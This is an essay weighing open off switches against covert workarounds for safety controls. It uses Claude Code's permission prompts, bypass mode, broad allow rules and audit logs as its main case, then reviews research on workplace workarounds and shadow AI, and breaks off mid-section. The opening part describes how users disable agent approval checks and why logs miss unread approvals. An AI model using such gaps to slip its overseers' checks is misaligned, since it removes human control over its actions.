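# Should Safety Controls Be Easy to Turn Off? Open Off Switches and Covert Workarounds

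## What does it mean to switch off a safety control openly?

A safety control is a technical check or rule that blocks, delays or warns against an action that could do harm. Examples include the guard over a saw blade, a browser's warning page and a rule that stops staff from installing software on office laptops. These controls slow users down or limit what they can do, so some users look for ways to get rid of them. Makers and employers therefore have to decide whether people may turn a control off, how much effort that should take, and who should know about it. Some people argue that users who cannot switch a control off openly will get round it in secret, which is worse. Others expect an easy switch mainly to increase the number of people who work unprotected.

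### A tired developer and five ways to deal with a prompt

Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, uses a language model to edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In its Manual mode, it stops before most shell commands and shows a permission prompt asking the user whether to go ahead. Shell commands are typed instructions to the operating system, and they can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* gives the example of a prompt to run a project's tests, which shows the purpose and the exact command, `npm test`. The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked about it again, approve it and switch to an automated reviewer (a second model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place), or refuse.

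Claude Code used to ask before every file write and shell command by default, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes as "purposefully conservative". Under that setting, nobody can start a large task and walk away. After approving enough requests, people also stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Newer versions normally start with the automated reviewer on, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The developer in this example still works in Manual mode, and by mid-afternoon she is sick of the questions.

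She can carry on reading each command, working out what it would do and refusing the ones that look wrong. If she types a reason next to her "no", the assistant receives it and continues from there.

She can also press yes without reading. The prompt still appears and she still answers it.

A third option is to save an allow rule, a setting that lets a class of commands run without a prompt. Choosing "Don't ask again" writes such a rule to a settings file in the project, where it also applies to later sessions. That rule covers only what the prompt named, but she can write a much wider one by hand. The single word `Bash`, the name of the shell, matches every shell command, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains. Rules that look narrower can have much the same effect. If she allows any command that begins with `python`, the assistant can run whatever it can write in Python, and Anthropic's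 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such rules as "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any command. The shell prompts stop, but the status bar still shows Manual mode.

The official off switch is bypass mode, a setting in which the assistant acts without permission prompts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains how to turn it on. The developer can use it only in sessions she started with it enabled, for instance with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The first time, a dialog asks her to accept responsibility for what the assistant does unchecked. The dialog does not return after she accepts, but the status bar shows "bypass permissions on" while the mode is active. Administrators can block the mode for everyone. Mistral has a similar "auto-approve" setting that an administrator can disable, and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, has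 a "full access" setting.

Finally, she can take the work to another tool with fewer checks, perhaps through a private account or on her own laptop. If her employer has approved that tool, she has only changed tools. If her employer doesn't know about it, this is shadow IT. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre defines this in *Shadow IT* (2023) as unknown assets that people in an organisation use for business purposes. These include personal cloud folders and routers brought in secretly. When the unapproved tool is an AI tool, this is usually called shadow AI.

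### What the employer and the maker can see

An employer can have Claude Code send a log of its activity to a server the employer chooses. Spencer Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that the log is opt-in and by default hides the text of prompts and the details of commands. Anthropic also collects operational metrics, which, according to its *Data usage*, contain no code or file paths. Users can opt out, and the metrics are generally off by default for customers who reach the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic can use the metrics it still receives to count approvals, hand-written allow rules and sessions that start in bypass mode.

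| What the developer does | Employer's log, if switched on | Maker's usage data | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each prompt and answers it | A yes or no each time | Approvals and refusals | Compliance |
| Presses yes unread | The same yes | The same approval | Nominal compliance |
| Writes a rule allowing every shell command | Commands approved by "config" | The existence of a broad rule | Nominal compliance |
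| Turns on bypass mode | The mode, beside each decision | Sessions started in bypass mode | Open disablement |
| Moves to a tool unknown to the employer | At most, less activity | At most, less activity | Covert workaround |

Open disablement means turning a control off with a switch its maker provides, so that others can see or record that it is off. A covert workaround is a way of doing the work that avoids the control without the knowledge of the people responsible for it. In nominal compliance, the control is on but no longer checks anything because of habit or loose settings.

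Nominal compliance is the hardest of these to detect. The log that Anthropic documents records a source for every decision. When a saved rule lets a command through, the source is "config", but that label also covers company policy, harmless tools and the automated reviewer, and the entry does not identify the rule that matched. No field records whether anyone read a prompt. The closest substitute is an optional trace, still in beta, that times how long the assistant waited for a decision. An answer within half a second is suspicious, but a slow one may only mean that the developer was away. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex can export its approval decisions too, but a recorded approval doesn't show whether the developer paid attention to the request.

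These definitions do not depend on intent. A developer who writes a very broad allow rule may have nothing to hide, and a colleague who opened the settings file would find it, but she still counts as protected in any tally of people working in Manual mode. Switching off a control openly can also go unnoticed. An employer who never turned on the log cannot use it to find out about bypass mode. And when a developer follows a session on her computer from a phone or browser, the mode shown in Anthropic's display there does not change if she switches to bypass mode at the terminal.

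Switching off safety controls is also a matter of degree. Many assistants can run commands inside a sandbox, an enforced boundary on which files and network addresses a program can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes this boundary, which limits what Codex can touch, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. Full access removes both. A developer can also turn off the approval prompts but keep a boundary, and Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers. Someone who follows that advice keeps far more protection than someone who uses bypass mode without isolation on a laptop that holds customer passwords, though both sessions have the same mode label in the log.

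### The case for an easy, visible switch

The argument for an open switch rests on four claims, and evidence could overturn any of them separately.

The case for an off switch begins with the claim that people get round a control because it is in their way. If that is right, evasion should rise and fall with the burden of the control. NCSC reasons like this about shadow IT, which it attributes mostly to staff trying to do their job with inadequate tools, and it advises organisations to avoid unnecessary lockdowns. OpenAI makes a similar claim in a heading on its alignment blog, "Approval friction harms security". But NCSC also lists causes that an off switch would not address, including too little storage space, the lack of an approved video-conferencing tool, and users who do not realise that a personal app carries any risk.

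The argument also requires that hidden evasion do more harm than open disablement. One reason it might is that shadow IT could carry no risk or a critical one and, in NCSC's words, "The organisation simply doesn't know." The agency makes the same point about AI tools in the line that gave ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know* its headline. Another reason is that hidden evasion can remove other protections along with the control. If a developer turns on bypass mode in the approved assistant, commands that her employer has forbidden outright stay forbidden, an attempt to delete her whole home directory still brings up a prompt by default, and the log keeps running. If she moves to a private account, she loses all of this, and the service may store the company's data or use it to improve its product, a danger that NCSC raised in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's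 *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The claim would fail where the unapproved tool was safer, and it could be tested by comparing the damage per person under each arrangement.

Even if both of those hold, the switch must replace hidden evasion rather than add to it. Counting the people who use the switch cannot establish this, because the count does not show what they would have done without it. That requires figures for hidden evasion before and after the switch arrived, or from comparable workplaces with and without one. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one case that shows how replacement might work. Kai was an engineer at a company where engineers hated the approval prompts, but skipping them was too dangerous to allow. He built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to a human for review over Slack, then shelved it once Anthropic released its automated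 reviewer. The official option replaced a home-made one, but it was a different control, and the story comes from the company selling it.

Lastly, someone has to act on what an open switch makes visible. An employer who collects logs but never reads them gains nothing from the switch. Makers sometimes do act. In August 2026, Anthropic cited its counts of approvals, broad allow rules and bypass sessions as grounds for making the automated reviewer the default. But NCSC warns that when an organisation punishes people for shadow IT, their peers keep quiet about their own. By the same logic, if an employer reprimands people for using an open switch, most will soon return to covert workarounds.

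### The case against

The opposing view is that an easy off switch also affects people who would never evade a control. Most users keep the settings they are given. They grumble at the prompts and answer some carelessly, but they would not look for a flag with "dangerously" in its name, let alone move company code to a private laptop. An off switch one click away offers all of them the choice when they are most annoyed. If a few secret evaders start using the switch openly, but many more protected users also turn the control off, the workplace becomes more transparent but less safe. Makers also rely on people keeping defaults. When Anthropic changed the starting mode, users who had never chosen one got the new mode automatically, and only those who had chosen a different setting might be asked about it. This is evidence of how makers plan, but it doesn't show how many people would keep a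 default they could change with one click.

An official switch may also change what people regard as normal. The forum post *--dangerously-skip-permissions* complains that even some people focused on AI safety often let coding assistants run completely unrestricted, which it calls a bad standard. It acknowledges that no catastrophic accident has happened yet, but predicts that models will become more dangerous. People who get used to running assistants this way while the risk is low could easily continue after it rises.

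On this view, switching off a control openly does little to make up for the lost protection. A log entry cannot restore a deleted database, and the people whose records were in it had no say in whether the developer left the approval prompts on. Even careless approval may be better than none, because a user who approves nearly everything might still stop at a command to wipe a production server. In bypass mode, most such commands would run without her approval.

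### Where the two views collide

Both sides could be right about the people they have in mind. Much of the dispute depends on how many newcomers the switch attracts for each hidden evader who starts using it instead. Let H be the average extra harm from a hidden evader, and D the average extra harm from someone who uses the open switch, both measured against a user who answers prompts with care. Each evader who converts reduces harm by H − D, and each newcomer adds D. The switch therefore reduces total harm only if it attracts fewer than (H − D) / D newcomers per convert. If, hypothetically, hidden evasion were three times as harmful as open disablement, the switch would break even at two newcomers per convert and increase total harm above that.

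The limit is much tighter for nominal compliance. A developer who approves everything unread is about as exposed as one in bypass mode, so H and D are nearly equal and the limit is close to zero. Moving her to the open switch helps only if someone notices and responds, for instance by giving her a sandbox, which lowers D. At the other extreme, a control that never protected anyone, often called security theatre, has a D close to zero, so newcomers lose almost nothing by switching it off.

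## Why do people work around safety controls?

The case for an open off switch starts from the claim that people work around a control because it gets in their way. Researchers who have asked employees in offices, hospitals and factories mostly agree. They relied mainly on interviews and questionnaires, which are good at tracing how an awkward control leads to a workaround but much worse at showing how much evasion would stop if the control were less awkward.

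### Passwords and patience

*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) disputed the view, common in security departments in the 1990s, that users are careless by nature. Adams and Sasse collected 139 answers to a web questionnaire, about half from one technology company, and then interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. Half of the questionnaire's respondents wrote their passwords down in some form, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share may have been higher.

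The interviewees blamed the rules. One wrote his password down because he had to change it every month. Others added a number to an old password each month (name1, name2 and so on), then lost track of the current version and wrote that down too. The technology company also insisted on individual passwords for people who worked in groups and wanted shared ones. The construction firm required group passwords even for personal material such as email, and its staff rejected that just as firmly.

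Adams and Sasse also thought that people who had to get round one rule lost respect for the company's security as a whole and became more willing to give their passwords away. If they were right, a badly designed control makes other controls less effective, even well-designed ones.

Friction was only part of their explanation. Many users did not know how password cracking works, and neither company had done much to teach them. One thought his wife's maiden name was safe because a stranger was unlikely to guess it. An easier password rule would not have stopped another user, who borrowed colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that they would get the blame if anything went wrong.

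Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) developed the point about effort into a general account in *The Compliance Budget*. They asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security rules. The reasons they gave were the drawbacks and benefits of complying, both for themselves and, as they saw it, for the company. The compliance budget is the limited effort a person will put into security. Once it runs out, compliance falls.

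The burdens of safety controls add up, so nobody can predict whether people will evade a control from its burden alone. An employee who has already changed a password and waited ten minutes for a slow connection may skip a check that takes five seconds. A company can therefore improve compliance with its other rules by dropping a pointless one, and Beautement and colleagues advise managers to reserve employees' limited effort for the rules that matter most. Approval fatigue among developers is similar, although they run out of attention rather than effort.

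Seventeen interviews can suggest that there is a limit to the effort people will put into following rules, but can't show where it is. Unless researchers measure that effort beforehand, they can explain almost any breach afterwards by saying that the person had had enough.

### Staff who invent their own protection

A larger study, *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), analysed 118 interviews with employees of a multinational company in Britain and the United States. All 118 knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many of those who broke the rules were still trying to be careful. When they thought they couldn't follow the official policy, they devised unofficial protections, which Kirlappos and colleagues called shadow security. One man had no encrypted memory stick, so he moved files on an ordinary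 one and deleted them afterwards. Thirty-seven people wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used, and took some care over where they kept the list.

Of the 118 people interviewed, 47 said that following the security rules slowed their main work. Fifty-three had found that a control blocked it outright, and 43 said they had resorted to unapproved practices in such situations. One had learned from colleagues to ask outside contacts to change a file's extension so that it would reach him. Thirteen mentioned people using a colleague's account because their own access took so long to arrive. In one team, a new member got his access about four months after joining, when he was about to leave.

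Shadow security lowers the harm done by hidden evasion, which matters when comparing it with an open switch. An employee who deletes the files from the stick exposes the company less than one who leaves them there. The gain may be smaller than he thinks, since other people can often recover deleted files. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that home-made protection gives a false sense of security because employees guard only against the risks they understand.

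Line managers could often see these workarounds, though the security department and senior management usually couldn't. Some line managers approved because they too cared more about getting the work done. Fifty-seven interviewees said they had worked out what security required through their manager or colleagues, but the three managers in the sample had received no security training. Some employees had tried to complain openly, and eight said nothing had come of their concerns.

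The figures come from volunteers. The company invited staff through its email newsletter, the first 120 to respond got an interview slot, and each participant received the equivalent of $40. People with a grievance about security may well have replied faster. Research beyond that company also supports the idea. Kirlappos's (2016) doctoral thesis, also called *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, added a second large organisation and drew on 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses in all. Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub (2024), in *Beyond the Office Walls*, found shadow security among 20 people who worked remotely. In their account, employees compare the employer's rules with their own idea of sensible security, and are more likely to comply the more closely the two match.

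### Barcodes in hospitals

A nurse who works around a control can injure someone else. In barcode-assisted medication administration, the nurse scans the codes on the medicine's packaging and the patient's wristband, and the computer checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are correct. Koppel and colleagues (2008) documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the protocol of a later study. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts. Others scanned medicines for several patients in advance and took them round together.

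When the patient's code is on the cart, a nurse can scan it without going near the patient. The computer finds a match either way, so a hospital relying on its scanning records would count the dose as checked.

*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, traces difficulties with barcode scanning to medicines and wristbands without a working barcode, inflexible or badly maintained systems, poor network connections and distractions on the ward. When a wristband won't scan, the nurse has to delay the medicine or work around the check. This is a different problem from a tedious prompt, and it would affect even the most conscientious nurse.

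Some of this research is circular, as *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* shows. In this scoping review of published studies, when it was unclear whether a behaviour was a workaround, the reviewers decided by looking at the cause reported in the study. For example, they counted failing to check a patient's wristband as a workaround when the study reported the time the check took as a barrier. They might not have counted a nurse who skipped the same check for no stated reason. Studies chosen this way will, almost by definition, link workarounds to obstacles.

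### Guards on machines

Many industrial machines have a guard with an interlock, a device that prevents dangerous movements while the guard is open. Operators defeat interlocks in simple ways. A guard door's switch, for instance, detects a matching part on the door, so an operator who fixes a spare copy of that part to the switch can run the machine with the door open.

German accident insurers have run two surveys on how common this is. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes the first, which collected 940 questionnaires from safety experts. On average, the experts estimated that workers in metalworking companies had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%, or 37% altogether. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the insurers' umbrella association, DGUV, reports a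 survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals in a wider range of industries. They estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, including 10% where the safeguard was permanently out of action. The lower overall figure may not reflect an improvement, because the estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. Both surveys collected estimates rather than counts of machines. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal, are attributed to defeated safeguards.

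The reasons fit the friction account well. In the newer survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting among the tasks for which workers most often defeat safeguards, 52.1% named setting up and 51.1% named repair. In all of these tasks, the worker usually needs to see the machine move at close range, which a closed guard prevents. The type of safeguard also mattered. While 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, only 14.9% said so of protective devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats, which workers generally find less of a hindrance. This comparison comes closer to testing the friction account than most of the evidence, because the same people judged both types, but some safeguards may also be easier to defeat than others, which could explain part of the difference.

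Lüken and colleagues also had inspectors examine 202 machines with defeated guards and question the operators. Some machines could not run in certain modes unless the guard was defeated. The operators also rated the danger of defeating the guard well below the inspectors' estimate, which suggests that misjudged risk contributed, along with inconvenience. The inspectors examined no machines with intact guards, so it is unclear whether those were any less of a nuisance.

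### How ISO 14119 tackles the motive

Machine designers have written the friction account into a standard, ISO 14119, which covers interlocks on guards. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines defeat as a "reasonably foreseeable action" that disables or bypasses an interlock, by hand or with easily found objects such as screws, coins, string and adhesive tape. One clause is titled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat".

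Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, an interlock maker's guide to the previous edition of the standard, gives the design steps in order. The designer begins with the basic requirements for fitting an interlock, then considers whether anyone is likely to want to defeat it. If so, the designer tries to remove the motive, for instance by providing a special mode for setting up, changing tools or finding faults. The designer adds extra obstacles to tampering only if a motive remains.

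A designer can use a method from DGUV's research institute to find out why operators might defeat a guard. The method is now part of the standard, according to DGUV's *MaSeM*. As DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) explains, someone who knows the machine goes through every task the guard affects and says what an operator would gain from defeating the guard, such as faster work or a better view. Each task then gets a rating.

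| Incentive to defeat the guard | When the rating applies | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Defeating the guard brings no advantage | Nothing |
| Present | Defeating it brings at least one slight or clear advantage | Look for improvements |
| High | The task is impossible with the guard working, or happens in a mode not meant for it | Change the machine, which is unsafe |

DGUV bases a guard's rating on the worst task and does not allow averaging, because an operator who defeats the guard for a rare job may never restore it, leaving the machine unprotected during all the other jobs.

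Suppose a lathe runs only with its door shut, but the operator has to watch the tool meet the metal during setup. The operator then has a strong incentive to bypass the door switch. The designer could add a setup mode in which the lathe runs with the door open at a safely limited speed. On a machine that workers have to reach into all day, a light curtain might work better than a door. If some incentive remains, the designer can hide the switch or pair it with a uniquely coded part, so that a spare from another machine won't activate it.

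Fortress Safety complained during the latest revision that the emphasis was still on making safety controls harder to defeat. In its view, a maker who does only that moves the problem elsewhere.

The standard is some evidence for this approach because it reflects what safety engineers have concluded from experience, but it doesn't test that conclusion. A clear drop in defeated guards after designers adopted the approach would be better evidence. The German surveys don't show such a drop in metalworking, but a company may keep a machine for 20 or 30 years, so it takes a long time before most machines in use follow a new design rule.

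### Other explanations

DGUV states the friction claim most strongly in its guidance for companies, which says that workers defeat a protective device only if it gets in the way of operating the machine. The 2011 method makes a more qualified claim. It says that workers will usually leave an unobtrusive guard alone, but that when there is an incentive to defeat a guard, whether a worker does so also depends on how fed up that worker is and what the company tolerates.

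Tolerance seems to matter. Lüken and colleagues noticed that operators who defeated a guard often suffered no consequences and finished their work faster. In DGUV's newer survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard. Companies that tolerated the practice had defeated safeguards on 33% of their machines, compared with 22.9% in companies that did not. But the survey measured tolerance by whether a superior had known of a case, and superiors are more likely to notice a defeated safeguard when there are many. Some of the difference may therefore arise because widespread evasion makes a company look tolerant. Leniency also doesn't easily explain why companies that did not tolerate the practice still had defeated safeguards on 22.9% of their machines.

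Kirlappos and colleagues doubt that punishment would help much in offices. So many employees break security rules that a company could not discipline them all, and a threat that nobody carries out doesn't deter. This is a reasonable argument about the usual half-hearted enforcement, but we can't infer much from it about what strict enforcement of a few important rules would achieve.

Colleagues also teach each other what is acceptable, and these norms explain the spread of a workaround better than its invention. The file-extension trick, for example, passed from one employee to another. In factories, 21.3% of DGUV's respondents had seen the machine manufacturer's own staff defeat safeguards, and in several cases its fitters had shown customers how. Colleagues can also encourage each other to follow the rules. One of the 118 interviewees had a teammate who turned people's screens upside down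 if they left them unlocked, and 20 said that their colleagues' example or reminders made them more careful. In Godlove's survey of 150 remote workers, cited by Alromaih and colleagues, social pressure was among the factors that moderately explained how willing people were to follow security guidelines.

The evidence that personality explains workarounds is weaker. Njenga, Nyamandi and Segooa (2024), in *A model on workarounds and information security integrity*, surveyed 207 people in Gauteng, South Africa. Of five possible predictors of workarounds, two stood out: individualism, meaning a preference for independence and one's own goals over the group's, and the characteristics of the person's job. They recommend training and supervising individualists. But they recruited through LinkedIn and Facebook without random sampling, and asked about character and workarounds in the same questionnaire,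 so a respondent who likes to seem independent could have scored high on both. The result for job characteristics also suggests that personality is not the only factor.

Convenience is the hardest explanation to separate from friction. The man with the unencrypted memory stick didn't have an encrypted one, but he also said that his way was quicker and easier than following the policy. Every control takes its users some time or effort, so "it was in my way" can describe a nurse whose scanner won't read a wristband or an office worker saving half a minute. Staff who take their work to an unapproved AI tool could also have either reason. The difference matters for the argument about off switches because a person who can't otherwise do the job will probably find a way round the control whether or not there is a switch, while somebody who wants to save half a minute may be one of the newcomers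 who would bypass it only if a switch made that easy.

### Is friction the cause?

People who explain why they broke a rule have good reason to blame the rule. Many of the employees who spoke to Kirlappos and colleagues knew that what they did was insecure, and justified it. Alromaih and colleagues list this kind of bias among the limits of their study. They tried to reduce it with indirect questions, which let participants answer as if they were someone else. Still, when several people independently describe borrowing a login while waiting for access, the delay very likely contributed. Interview studies usually lack a comparison with people who faced the same delay and waited.

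Watching people at work avoids some of these problems. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, published in 2020, draws on disguised observation of nurses in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The researchers recorded workarounds as they happened and modelled which circumstances were associated with them, so the results did not depend on what nurses chose to admit. But they did not control those circumstances. A busy ward may have both more scanning problems and less supervision, and relying on observation alone makes it hard to tell which of the two leads to workarounds.

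To test directly whether making a control less burdensome reduces workarounds, researchers would ease the control for some workers, leave it unchanged for others and count the workarounds in each group. Alromaih and colleagues, Njenga and colleagues, the Dutch researchers and DGUV all studied existing burdens without changing them.

The evidence still supports a modest version of the claim. When a control blocks necessary work, many people work around it, including people who care about safety. Studies using quite different methods have found this in offices, hospitals and factories. The evidence is weaker for controls that are only tedious, because habit, lenient managers and colleagues' example could explain much of the evasion. It also doesn't show how much evasion would fall if controls were less burdensome.

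Even when people clearly work around a control because it gets in the way of their work, an off switch is only one possible solution. A designer who follows ISO 14119 would first look for a safe way to do the task that the control blocks.

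## Does banning a tool stop people using it?

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* reports that roughly one in four employers began with a ban. DNV, which sells security services, thinks such bans backfire because employees who get no approved tool turn to unapproved ones, where the employer can't see what they do.

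The argument for an open off switch also applies to workplace bans on chatbots. A ban gives employees no permitted way around it, so their reactions show what people do without one. Some stop using chatbots, some continue in secret, and some switch to a tool the ban doesn't cover. An employer would need to know the size of each group to judge whether the ban has done more good than harm. Surveys of shadow AI mostly count the people who continue in secret.

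### What employees admit to

The largest of these surveys comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Among employees who used AI at work, 44% had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Excluding those who had done so only rarely, the shares were 31% and 42%.

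People can hide their use of AI without a covert workaround. For example, an employee can write a report with the company's own chatbot and let her manager think she wrote it unaided.

Gillespie and colleagues also compared workplaces with different AI policies. They grouped three kinds of behaviour: breaking AI policies, uploading company information to public AI tools and uploading copyrighted material. Where the employer had banned generative AI, 67% of AI users admitted to such behaviour. The share was 56% where a policy guided AI use, 38% where employees didn't know whether there was a policy, and 33% where there was no policy. They take this as a sign that outright bans may be ineffective.

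The figures are weak evidence that banning AI leads to more misuse. Part of the gap comes from the question itself, because nobody can break a policy that doesn't exist. The percentages also leave out everyone who doesn't use AI, including people who stopped because of the ban. In a hypothetical company, 90 people use AI and 30 of them upload things they shouldn't. The company bans AI and 60 people stop using it. The 30 who ignore the ban are the less careful ones, and 20 of them upload things they shouldn't. The rate among users has doubled from 33% to 67%, but the number of offenders has fallen by a third. Leaks can also lead to bans, as happened at Samsung.

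Some people do obey rules against using a tool. Of the 27% of employees who never used AI at work, 14% said one reason was that the tools were not approved or allowed. That is about 4% of all employees, in a survey where only 6% reported a ban. Many of that 4% may work for employers that have not approved the tools but have not banned AI altogether. Even so, the number is large enough to cast doubt on the idea that everyone ignores such rules.

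In a more recent survey, Wakefield Research asked 1,250 office workers directly about forbidden tools. It conducted the survey in April 2026 for PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT incidents. The workers were in the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan, and all worked outside IT at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), two-thirds of those who had ever used AI for work had used tools they believed company policy did not allow.

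Because of this use, 53% of the users received informal feedback and 48% faced formal consequences such as a warning. If those answers are accurate, employers notice a good deal of shadow AI, and punishing it has not made it rare. But the rules may not have seemed very serious. Of all the office workers surveyed, 87% believed that their company's leaders trusted employees to choose the AI tools that suited their work, and 81% thought that leaders had different rules or got different treatment. As with defeated machine guards, if superiors tolerate people breaking a rule, its results are poor evidence of what a firm rule would do.

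PagerDuty also asked why people who use AI at work would hide it. A third would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers, and 30% because company policies are restrictive. A more permissive policy would remove the second reason, but not necessarily the fear of scrutiny. And 39% of those surveyed would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk being told they can't, which suggests that even an employer willing to approve tools may not receive many requests.

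### Why the estimates differ so much

Published figures for shadow AI run from less than a third of employees to more than three-quarters. Most of them answer different questions.

In a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI*, 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. Many employers had no objection or no policy at the time, so these users were not necessarily breaking a rule. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that 80% of American office workers use AI but only 22% rely exclusively on tools from their employer. The 22% excludes employees who use a public chatbot with their manager's permission, so these figures don't show how many people broke a rule either. Research described in TechTarget's *With shadow AI, sometimes the cure is worse than the disease* asked about "unsanctioned" tools, which could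 mean forbidden tools or merely tools that nobody had approved. A survey by the IT company TrustedTech, covered in Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*, found a large difference by rank.

| Survey | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn | 78% of AI users | Bringing their own AI tools to work |
| PagerDuty | 66% of people who have used AI for work | Ever using a tool they believed was not allowed |
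| TrustedTech | 65% of decision-makers, 31% of other employees | Using unapproved tools |
| TechTarget | 53% of knowledge workers | Using unsanctioned tools |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 44% of employees who use AI | Ever using AI in ways that break policy |

The denominators matter as much as the definitions. The same number of people is a larger share of AI users than of all employees. Asking whether someone has "ever" done something also gives a higher figure than asking about a normal week.

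Self-reports can be wrong in either direction. Employees may not admit to breaking rules even in an anonymous survey, so Gillespie and colleagues suspect that their figures are too low. Employees also can't report a breach accurately if they don't know the rule. In the same survey, 19% of employees did not know whether their employer had a policy on generative AI, and 56% of AI users had used a tool without knowing whether it was allowed.

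Most of the sponsors also have something to sell. A high figure helps a company that sells monitoring, and it helps Microsoft, which sells employers an AI assistant that can replace unapproved ones. This is a reason to look closely at how a sponsor defined shadow AI, but it doesn't make the figures false. KPMG helped fund the Melbourne survey, and although the university's researchers worked independently, their estimate of concealment is among the higher ones. Surveys this different can't show whether shadow AI is growing, and none of them compares the same employees before and after a ban.

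### Who obeys a ban?

Danish researchers found clearer signs that restrictions deter people. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025) reports a survey of 18,000 workers in 11 occupations in which chatbots could save time, such as journalism, accounting and software development. Workers saw a good deal of potential in ChatGPT, but employer restrictions often kept those who wanted to use it from using it for work, even though they had easy access to it at home.

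Nearly a third of the employees TrustedTech surveyed said they would continue using AI even if workplace rules prohibited it and they could face disciplinary action. DNV could cite this as evidence that bans fail, but about two-thirds did not say they would defy one. Answers about a hypothetical ban are also only a rough guide to how people would behave.

A ban on a tool burdens some people much more than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals about generative AI. One described going through a thousand lines of code character by character with a screen reader, which could take a whole day. ChatGPT identified missing parentheses on line 998. He would lose far more from a ban than a colleague who uses a chatbot to polish emails, so he would have a much stronger reason to get round it.

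Employers can also enforce a ban with software. Netskope, a security company that monitors and filters the internet traffic of its customers' employees, found that 90% of organisations block some AI apps, with an average of 10 each. The most often blocked were ZeroGPT, which tries to detect text written by AI, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. In a year, the number of AI apps that Netskope tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600, but the average number used per organisation rose only from 6 to 8. Netskope concludes that blocking has generally been very effective.

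Blocking probably helped keep unwanted apps out, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. Few employees would have tried most of those 1,600 apps anyway. An employee who can't open DeepSeek can often open ChatGPT or Gemini instead, so obeying the ban is only a small inconvenience. Keeping people away from every chatbot would be much harder, and Netskope's filters don't work on employees' private phones. Half of PagerDuty's respondents had used personal devices to do work tasks with AI.

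### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT nationwide over privacy concerns, with almost no warning. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared how more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Because the ban applied only in Italy, activity in the other two countries shows roughly what Italian developers would have done without it.

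Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for download. On a typical day, about 2.4% of the developers who listed an employer or other organisation published one. In Italy this share fell by about half over the first two working days of the ban, but over the next three they found no significant difference from the other countries. Meanwhile, Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and more of them used Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Kreitmeir and Raschky infer that developers lost time finding a way round the ban and then went back to work as before.

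The increase in VPN searches and Tor use is good evidence that some people evaded the ban within days. Both measures cover all internet users, so they don't show how many of those people were developers. The recovery also has other possible explanations. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available. Some developers could have switched tools, and others may have written their code without help. Releases are also rare, and the broader measures of activity on GitHub showed no significant fall even in the first two days.

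*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian ban, estimates that developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. The ban probably deprived some developers of ChatGPT for a while, since productivity would have fallen little or not at all if everyone had switched on a VPN at once. Searches for VPNs returned to their earlier level after the authority lifted the ban, which suggests that people had been searching for them to reach ChatGPT.

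Employers can draw only limited conclusions from this, because the authority acted against OpenAI, not its users, and an Italian developer who used a VPN was not necessarily disobeying anyone who could dismiss him.

### Do approved tools bring people out of hiding?
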